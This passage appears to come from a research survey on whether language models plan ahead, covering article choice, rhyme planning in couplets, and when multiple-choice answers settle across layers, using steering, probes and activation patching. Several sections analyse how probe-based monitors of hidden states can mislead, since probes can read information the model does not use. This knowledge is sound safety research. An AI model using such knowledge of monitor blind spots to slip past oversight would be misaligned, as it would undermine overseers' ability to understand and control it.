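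A different objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. It would then retrieve the whole phrase and write the first part, which we would no more call planning than writing "New" at the start of "New York". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose the verb to fit the upcoming number in "there is 1 dog left", where the two are much less likely to form a unit. The number also comes from a subtraction, so the model has to work it out before it can choose the verb.

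I'm inclined to accept the reply for "is" and "are", though it doesn't settle how the articles work.

If "an accountant" were stored as one unit, a model should rarely write "accountant" after "a". Yet in the experiment with the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in up to 40% of cases. Even a stored phrase would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the model has to select it by its noun before writing "an". The possibility that the phrase is stored mainly weakens the idea that the model reasons backwards from a goal, and such reasoning is hard to observe in a plan that reaches only one token past the article.

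Chinese gives a further test because it puts a measure word, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", between a number and a noun, and the noun determines which measure word is right. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word. They weakened the features for one sentence's noun and strengthened those for another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52.2% in the strongest. But direct effects alone produced about half as much change, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. This makes the Chinese evidence weaker than the English, as does the small number of sentences.

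Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed a steering vector from questions with different answers, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and added it near the end of a question. The answers shifted towards the new noun, and the use of "a" and "an" shifted to match in every model.

Their result may differ from the failure of the small Qwen-3 models because Maar and colleagues insert the noun, while Hanna and Ameisen's main test requires the model to activate it unaided. In the 4B and 8B models, far fewer planning features were active when the model wrongly wrote "a" than when it correctly wrote "an". These models may have a working link from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough to use it.

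### Couplets and stories

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one token ahead. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines of verse and asked for a second line that rhymed. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The larger models show little sign of preparation at the start of the second line. Towards its end, features that mark an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features there represent the sound of the first line's last word, such as "-ayed", and attention carries this information forward until the model writes a rhyme. When the researchers amplified the line-ending features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some outputs rhymed over and over, as in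 "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The sound features at the end of the first line could still be a plan. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them and strengthened the sound features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling.

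To find out whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered line, then had the steered model fill it in. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. Without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of the altered lines. So the intervention changed the wording but didn't make it suit the new rhyme noticeably better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but show little backward planning, although the two largest models show a slight effect in the expected direction. The test may miss some preparation, since many lines can end in any of several rhymes without much adjustment.

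In some couplets, the model did have features for a particular word active shortly before it wrote that word. In a line ending "in the night", for example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in fragments of simple children's stories. In one, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it"; amplifying the "night" feature changed this to "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

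Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even at 14B only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and showed this adaptation. Stronger steering could force the word into places where it didn't fit. These results show that a model can sometimes prepare for a word that researchers insert, but they are weaker evidence that it does so on its own. Hanna and Ameisen also found these features in only a small minority of couplets.

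### Planning or improvising

Other researchers have tried to label individual predictions as planned or not. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, look for a sparse feature that is active while the model predicts the next token, $y_n$, and that concerns a later token, $y_m$. They require two things:

- *Future-token encoding*: the vector that the feature adds to the hidden state, when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, ranks $y_m$ among its top tokens.
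- *Precursor influence*: subtracting a multiple of that vector at an earlier position changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears, the model is *improvising*. The researchers answer "can't say" if the later token already occurs in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

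These criteria resemble Hanna and Ameisen's, but Nainani and colleagues require the words in between to change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen require the representation to produce words that suit the goal. This difference matters for the couplets, where the words changed without suiting the new rhyme. Read literally, the second criterion would exclude "an accountant", which has no token between the article and the noun, although Nainani and colleagues intend their criteria to cover adjacent tokens.

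They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python exercises that its instruction-tuned version had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the rest neither label. In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python counts as element 1. After "sorted(marks", it wrote a comma and then an instruction that ended in "x[1]". A feature promoting "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the instruction. The comma resembles "an" because it is the right token only if something particular follows.

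Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to write a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", and its correct formula contained a "2". Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for this "2" back to a feature at the word "find". But the model reads from left to right, so at "find" it has no information about which number the function should compute, and the feature can't encode a plan for that formula. Suppressing the feature must have disturbed something else that the model later needed, so a feature can meet the criteria for planning without encoding a plan.

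The untuned version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. It still showed signs of planning, sometimes towards a wrong token. In the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. However, the planning exercises might be harder, and there are few of them.

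Gemma-2-2B improvised when writing verse. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented its rhyme before starting the line. A reader could not tell from the text alone which model had planned.

### What a passive monitor would have seen

Suppose a monitor records the hidden states at "is" and reports every noun it finds, without changing anything. In the 14B model, it would often report "accountant" before the article appeared. This would be useful for predicting the noun, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether the noun affected the article.

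The 14B model had many active planning features when it correctly wrote "an", and only slightly fewer when it wrongly wrote "a". A monitor that treated those features as proof of backward planning would therefore flag both cases. In the 4B and 8B models, the number of active features separated successes from failures fairly well, but a threshold set on those models would not work for the 14B model. The monitor would also find about as many features for nouns that take "a" as for nouns that take "an", though removing the features for "a" nouns hardly changes the article.

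Rhymes can mislead a monitor in the same way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there.

A monitor could do better by calculating the circuit as well as listing the active features. For "an", a larger share of the influence passed through the noun when the model succeeded than when it failed. The calculation requires no intervention, but it took Hanna and Ameisen a minute or two per prompt on the 14B model, and it depends on transcoders that capture the relevant features.

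The monitor would also need a way to select which nouns to look for. Hanna and Ameisen chose descriptions with an expected answer, and Nainani and colleagues searched for planning only after the model had finished writing, when they knew every later token. For live use, Nainani and colleagues suggest treating any feature that promotes a token absent from the input as a candidate. "Accountant" would qualify, but so would any related word that the description activated, and the monitor would still have to intervene to identify which candidates had influenced the article.

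## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Someone writing the second line of a couplet can choose the rhyme word first and write the line to end on it, or start writing and look for a rhyme at the end. Both methods can produce the same line. In a language model, the hidden states should differ between the two, because a word chosen in advance has to be present in them before the line begins.

The best place to look for a planned rhyme is the line break after the first line. The forward pass there produces the first word of the second line, so a plan that shapes the whole line has to exist by then. Hidden states at the last word of the first line are less informative because they encode that word, and therefore its sound, whether or not the model is planning.

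### The carrot couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

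The researchers expected the model to improvise. It would reach "starving" with no rhyme prepared, and features for the poem's meaning and its sound would then combine to favour "rabbit". To check this, they traced the influences on "rabbit" backwards through the feature circuit, using a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to every later layer.

Many of these influences come from the line break. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words with a similar ending. Those features activate others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then activate features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit". So the model represents two candidates at once, though the experiment doesn't show that it compares them.

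Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the next line with "habit" and changed the rest of the line to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at each token in turn. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break.

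The circuit for the word "like" is evidence of backward planning. The "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are usually active before a comparison, and these help produce "like". Suppressing "rabbit" led to wording that suited "habit" instead. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

In a larger test, the researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the model will write towards an inserted word even when that word breaks the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder failed to capture the others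 or the model doesn't always plan.

Caution is also warranted because the test at each token used a single poem and the circuit describes a replacement model that only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that such circuits gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes rather than a representative sample. They got the carrot result by changing the real model, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of the replacement. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, though, because Anthropic has released neither the model nor the transcoder.

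### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues designed a simpler test that needs no transcoder. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight". For each pair of families, they computed a steering vector from the hidden states at the end of 85 lines from each family. They multiplied this vector by 1.5 and added it at a single layer and token while the model processed a new first line. For each of 20 test lines, they sampled the second line 50 times.

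They measure forward planning by how often the steered model ends its line in the new rhyme family. In all but two of the 23 models, this happened about as often as the unsteered model produced a correct rhyme. The two exceptions were small untuned models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

They measured backward planning in two ways. The first compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering at each position in the second line. It counts the positions at which the top token changes, and those at which the Kullback-Leibler divergence is greater than 1:

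$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities, and $D$ is zero if they are identical. In one example, the first line ends in "brick", and Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", the model instead favoured "enduring sun and rain". The two lines differ from the word after "enduring", before the rhyme itself, and "sun and" leads naturally to "rain".

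The second measure tests whether the wording suits the rhyme. Maar and colleagues delete the first line and the last word of the second, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every", and ask the model to complete the line. If the model returns to the original rhyme family more often than chance, the preceding words must have favoured that family. Every model did this, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme almost as much as unsteered lines favoured the original one. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, but their test was less sensitive because they kept the first line, which could still supply a rhyme.

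However, the test can also pick up the topic. A first line about the night will often lead to a second line about the moon, and "light" is then a likely ending even if the model didn't plan it. The chance level Maar and colleagues use, the average frequency of the other rhyme families, doesn't correct for this. Steering reduces the problem because the first line comes from a different family, but the added vector may encode some of the topics associated with "-ight" words.

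Maar and colleagues conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan implicitly. A more serious objection to this is that changing the hidden state at the end of the first line, where steering worked in every model, may be much like replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. The model has to read the first line's last word to know which rhyme it needs. The effect on "sun and" shows that the required sound influences the second line before its last word, but not that the model had chosen an ending before it began the line.

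Steering at the line break is a better test of that, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads. In four couplets, inserting only those heads' steered outputs recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference. The heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually near the end of that line. So the required sound is available throughout the line, but the model uses it mostly near the rhyme.

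The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent a particular word, not just a sound. Maar and colleagues looked for similar word-specific representations by steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This suggests that the larger model holds more information about the specific word. However, the steering vectors came from first lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light", so they may again reflect the topic.

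### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui examined separately whether the hidden state at the line break contains information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information. Steering tends to mix these two questions. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

As a control, they first trained linear probes on 1,000 sequences from the Pile, a large collection of general text, to predict the token a given distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Hidden states therefore don't normally encode the token eight places ahead, at least not in a form that a linear probe can learn from this much data.

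In the couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes predicted tokens at the same distance. Part of this difference arises because the first line of a couplet, unlike general text, limits the ending to words that rhyme. A probe that recovers "fright" from the hidden state can therefore learn that "night" often follows. The control shows that the signal is specific to rhyming, but the model may not have picked a word by the line break.

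Ma and Rui also compared the line break with the first token of the second line. Accuracy was often higher at the line break, which would not be expected if the information simply accumulated as the rhyme approached. In Gemma-3, the largest difference at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero, but in the largest model of each family the line break was clearly better. Choosing the layer with the largest difference inflates all these numbers somewhat, which matters most for the small differences.

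A monitor built on these probes would seem to work well, and to work better on larger models. These results alone could reasonably suggest that large models in all three families choose a rhyme at the line break.

### Swapping the state at the line break

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui applied activation patching to pairs of prompts with different rhymes, such as a line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". If $R'$ is the second prompt's rhyme family and $r_2$ is the word that ends the new line, the effect of swapping a state from the second prompt into the first is

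$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = P\left(r_2 \in R' \mid h_{\ell,i} \leftarrow h'_{\ell,i}\right) - P\left(r_2 \in R'\right)$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $h'_{\ell,i}$ is its replacement. The second term should be close to zero, since a line that follows "fright" seldom ends in a rhyme for "fear". In one successful swap, the model finished the "fright" couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear".

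The next table shows how often the line used the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the states at all layers at once. Each figure is based on 100 sampled lines.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break for the rhyme. The other models continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even where probes could read it at the line break. Swaps at the last word generally became more effective in larger Qwen3 models, while swaps at the line break had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B.

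Swapping one layer at a time shows how the information moves in Gemma-3-27B. At the last word, a swap works well in the early layers and loses most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. At the line break, the effect rises at about the same depth and peaks at layer 33, where 63% of lines take the new rhyme. We would expect this if attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break around layer 30 and the model then uses the copy, so that changing the original in later layers has little effect.

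Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these direct at least 95% of their attention from the line break to the last word. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a run of the unmodified prompt. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the rate from replacing the whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads and the feed-forward blocks at the line break had no effect.

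These figures are less precise than you would expect from the number of sampled lines, because the lines came from only five pairs of prompts and repeated samples from one pair tend to behave alike. Ma and Rui allow for this by treating the pair as the unit, which gives a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78 for the peak. At that layer, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Five pairs are few even for this kind of interval. Ma and Rui also chose the set of five heads partly because it scored better than sets of ten and fifteen.

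A separate steering experiment, with ten rhyme families and 20 test prompts for each, makes the main contrast more convincing. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no detectable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

### "Prolepsis" in small models

The same question arose when Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Claude experiment on two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using public cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin's paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, uses *prolepsis* to mean a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry the commitment forward and no later layer corrects it.

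One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose fourth stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and added a feature for "around", one token position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except one, where it rose to 0.457. This resembled the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the first version of the paper presented it as a replication of the planning site.

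However, the position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, not the line break. Intervening there could change the rhyme word even if the model were purely improvising. In July 2026, Jacopin published a corrected version, which keeps the finding that a single position matters but reports that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) then examined why the effect appears at the last token. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect there, each on the token it promotes, but these effects were far smaller. The location therefore shows where an added vector can most easily change the next token, not where the model decided on the rhyme.

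In a second experiment, Jacopin ended the prompt at the line break and steered the models there, leaving them the whole fourth line to plan and write. Gemma 2 2B began the line with the inserted word, "around", in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without steering. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," still rhymed with "about". Across 8,640 lines from three models, steering at the line break never reliably changed the rhyme.

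The failure could be due to the choice of features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a planned rhyme, whereas Jacopin selected features by the words they promote. A feature that promotes "around" may just make the model write it immediately. To avoid this problem, Jacopin replaced the model's entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the swap, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. It covered only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on such prompts.

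This agrees with Ma and Rui, who found no use of the line break in Gemma-3 models below 27 billion parameters. It also agrees with Nainani and colleagues, who observed an improvised "habit" in Gemma-2-2B.

The prolepsis study's results fit less well with those of Maar and colleagues. Jacopin tried six methods that don't use transcoders, including steering vectors, and none redirected the rhyme. The first version of the study treated transcoders as necessary for observing planning, but the corrected version limits this claim to a comparison with the six methods. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with ordinary steering vectors in all their models. The results probably differ because Jacopin added the vectors at the last token of the prompt and counted a success only if a target word became the most probable, while Maar and colleagues added them at the end of the first line and accepted any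 word with the right sound.

The claim that commitment is irrevocable also needs more support. In a test of factual recall on Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin swapped the hidden states at the subject of a sentence. Swaps in the first four layers changed 22.5% of predictions, and swaps in the last four changed none. Jacopin interprets this as a decision that the model can no longer reverse. But attention may already have copied the fact to the final position by the later layers, so changing the original would have no effect even if the model could still change its answer. Gemma-3-27B shows the same pattern at the last word of the first line, where swaps stop working once the rhyme information has moved to a later position.

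Size alone can't explain all these differences. The line break matters in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B but not in the smallest models, yet steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B and not in the larger Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training accounts for the difference.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Llama-3.1-70B illustrates the main risk for a monitor. A probe can predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break, but replacing that state almost never changes the rhyme. This can happen because the state and the rhyme both depend on the last word of the first line. Attention at the line break copies some of that word's sound into the state, which makes the probe accurate. When the model later produces the rhyme, it attends to the word again and does not use the copy.

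Jacopin measured such a copy. In the pairs of poems that differed by one word, the states at the line break also differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925 (identical directions would give 1). So Gemma 2 2B does record which word ended the line, but that record had no detectable effect on the rhyme. The swap did make the new line open with the other poem's word slightly more often, in 33 lines against 4. A state can therefore influence the next token without containing a plan for a later one.

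An unused copy of the rhyme sound may be enough for prediction alone. If every first line that ends in "fright" leads to a rhyme for "fright", a monitor can predict the sound of the ending without information about how the model produces it. But if the prompt asks for a second line that doesn't rhyme, the activations at the line break may still contain the sound of "fright", and a probe trained on couplets could predict a rhyme that the model has no tendency to write. Further training could also change or remove the copy without affecting the model's poems, because they don't depend on it.

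An unused copy is a worse basis for control. Editing the state at the line break to prevent a certain rhyme would often work in Gemma-3-27B but almost never in Llama-3.1-70B, though a probe gives a clear signal in both. The same applies to more serious outputs. For instance, a probe that seems to detect a coming refusal may be detecting the topic of the request, which the model uses elsewhere to determine whether to refuse.

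A failed swap is also ambiguous, because a model may keep the same information in two places. Maar and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma3 27B to the first line's last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed well with either one blocked and failed only when both were. A swap at one position would then leave the model with two conflicting rhymes, and it might use the unchanged one. A useful further test for Qwen3 and Llama-3 would be to block attention from the second line to the first line's last word and see whether the model can still rhyme using the copy at the line break. Success would show that the model can use that copy, but not that it normally does.

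Developers could run swaps like these before deployment to learn which positions affect the output, then have the monitor read only those. In Gemma-3-27B, it would read the line break from about layer 30 onwards. In the other models that Ma and Rui tested, it would read the last word of the first line. A monitor that predicts only the sound of the rhyme from that word would tell developers little more than they could learn by reading the poem.

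## The layer at which a multiple-choice answer settles

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, produced in one forward pass after it has processed the question. Any deliberation or commitment to an answer during that pass must happen from layer to layer, so layer depth can serve as a measure of time.

### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave four instruction-tuned models 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining facts), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level science). Every question had four options, and the prompt ended in "The correct option is: (", so that the next token should be a letter. They applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt after every layer and ranked the four letters.

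For each question, they followed the letter that came first at the top layer. If $\bar r_\ell$ is that letter's average rank at layer $\ell$, the *hard decision layer* is the one at which the average falls most:

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\left(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_{\ell}\right)$$

The formula printed in their paper has the sign reversed, so it would select the largest rise instead of the largest drop. In Qwen3-4B, the average rank of the letter the model eventually chose on CommonsenseQA fell from 2.42 just before layer 25 to 1.01 at that layer. A letter ranked at random would average 2.5.

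The next table gives the accuracy of the lens's top letter on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it onwards | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The answer settled at nearly the same layer for every dataset. In Qwen and Llama, the two models tested further, the layer also stayed the same when questions had three or five options.

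Any curve that falls has a steepest step, so finding such a layer means little by itself. It becomes evidence when the step is large and recurs at the same depth. Qwen meets both conditions, but the other models are less clear. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual winner's average rank in Llama was still 1.97 at layer 18, so another letter must have been ahead in at least about a third of the questions. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro also rose from 0.45 to 0.59 in the remaining layers. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was well above chance before its hard decision layer.

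SuperGPQA is the main exception to the fixed position. The layer moved to 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite. Fine-tuning moved Llama's back to 18, although Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the layer as invariant to fine-tuning. Llama's final accuracy on these questions was only 0.32 before fine-tuning. A model that is close to guessing may have no strong preference among the letters, so with only 100 questions the steepest step could shift by chance.

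The answer settled relatively earlier in the larger models. Across the four models, the layer where it settled ranged from 56% of the way up in Llama to 80% in Granite. But the models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Qwen may choose its answer before the jump that the logit lens shows at layer 25. If the model had chosen "yellow" at layer 15, in a format that the lens can't decode, and worked out at layer 25 that yellow was option A, the lens would show the same jump.

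The effect of the labels is some evidence for this. Switching from letters to roman numerals changed how the model had to express its answer but not the questions themselves. On QASC with letters, Qwen's accuracy was 0.70 from layer 25 onwards and 0.72 at the end. With numerals, it was 0.57 from layer 25 onwards but 0.77 at the end. Qwen could evidently answer the questions at least as well with numerals, yet the lens often didn't show the right label until later. Accuracy also rose more gradually with numerals, though this could be the combined effect of sudden steps at different layers in different questions.

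Matching an answer to its label is called *symbol binding*, which *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) introduced as a skill that models have to varying degrees. To find out when it happens, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on school science questions to predict which of four options Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B would choose. The probes could identify the chosen option from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had read the words "Answer: (" that ask for a letter. At those later tokens, the chosen option became readable only in later layers.

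Wong and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that the first option might carry the letter C, and applied the same probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's position in the list but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they identified the letter but no longer the position. This is good evidence that the two models represent the winning option before they represent its letter.

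It is less clear whether the models use the early representation. Replacing the part of the state that these probes read had a negligible effect on the answer when done at the line break after the last option, but a large effect when done at the final "(". The early signal could be an unused copy, like the rhyme sound in Llama-3.1-70B.

Another of their experiments suggests the models do use something they record while reading the options. At the line break after each option, a separate probe reads a single number that indicates whether the model will choose that option. Wong and colleagues took two prompts with different correct letters and copied this number between options with the same letter. The edit restored 75% to 87% of the difference in the original letter's logit in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. Both results would make sense if the model marks each option as it reads it and later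 attends to those marks directly, without relying on a summary after the last option.

### What patching shows about the jump

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens with activation patching at the last token of the prompt. They ran the model on the same question with its options in two orders, then copied the hidden state at one layer from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to produce the letter from the run it came from. Under the lens, that letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, so the lens showed the choice two to five layers later than patching did.

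Even at layer 24, the model may represent the option's position in the list but not its label. Layer 29 became important when the correct option had the same position in both prompts but one prompt used letters and the other numerals. With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct labels at layer 29. A measure based only on labels would therefore place the commitment at layer 29, even if the model had selected the option by layer 24.

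A single attention head produced most of the effect at layer 24. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar head in a Llama-3 model. They asked questions with and without a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In the cases where the passage changed the model's answer, they patched components and found that one head in layer 17 had by far the strongest effect. In the three directions that captured most of the variation, the hidden states for the four answers overlapped before this head and formed four separate clusters after it. When persuasion succeeded, the state jumped from one cluster to another.

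The jump is abrupt because one head copies whichever option it attends to. A one-dimensional feature at the option tokens largely determines where that head attends. Heads in earlier layers write this feature in response to keywords in the passage, so they largely determine the answer before the jump.

Layer 17 is very close to Llama's hard decision layer, and would be the same layer if Sun and colleagues count from zero, as many researchers do. Neither team tested whether the head causes the jump in the lens. A fairly simple test would be to remove the head's output and see whether the winning letter still rises at layer 18.

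Until someone does this, the hard decision layer is best understood as the depth at which the answer's label becomes readable. Consistent with this interpretation, Qwen's top token also tended to settle around layer 25 on open-ended maths problems, where the model had no options to choose from. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal present this result as preliminary. If it holds up, layer 25 may be where Qwen converts many kinds of content into output tokens.

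### Early guesses and late revisions

The near-chance accuracy below the hard decision layer may also come from the lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the logit lens mostly yields rare tokens in the early layers of four older models, probably because it misreads those layers. With the tuned lens, they mostly found common tokens instead. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked highest in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the last layer.

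Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern *guess-then-refine*. The model first guesses from word frequency because it has little context, then corrects the guess as attention brings in more of the text.

The guesses could instead be an artifact of the tuned lens. It is trained to imitate the final output, so when a state is uninformative, it minimizes its error by predicting common words. To check this, Gupta and colleagues cut the weight of "the" in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still very often the top prediction in early layers. This makes a simple frequency bias less likely, but it doesn't show that later layers use the guess.

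Gupta and colleagues also followed the answer letters on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. In Pythia, all four letters rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers. The leading letter then changed several times, with some preference for A in the middle layers. They describe this second phase as deliberation between the options. But their curves average each letter's rank over many questions, so a change of leader can come from a bias shared by many questions, such as the one towards A, rather than from deliberation on any single question.

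The patching experiment supports only the division into two phases. It replaced the state at the answer position of an MMLU question with one from a sentiment task whose valid answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter after a swap in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in the later layers. So by some middle layer, the state determines which kind of answer the model will give. The experiment did not test whether the balance between A and B in later layers affects the final choice.

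In Llama3-8B, the tuned lens placed the phase change at a later layer than patching did, because "neutral" or a lowercase letter was among the top-ranked tokens. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge a similar problem with their own measure. They track only the exact labels, so a layer that favours "b" or "second" doesn't count as favouring B.

The layer at which a token becomes readable also depends on the token. In Gupta and colleagues' models, words like "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For facts that take three tokens to write, Pythia's first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict, as "York" is once "New" is in the text. A monitor that reads every token at the same layer would therefore read some long after they had settled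 and others too early.

In newer models, the lens's prediction for many tokens settles only in the last quarter of the layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the share of such tokens in six models. It was 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six. In those five, for most tokens, a monitor that read only the first three quarters of the layers would record a prediction that had not yet settled.

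### Comparison with human processing

People also revise first impressions. Asked for the capital of Illinois, many think of Chicago before they remember Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for a similar change inside 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to compare the two answers at each layer:

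$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{competitor})$$

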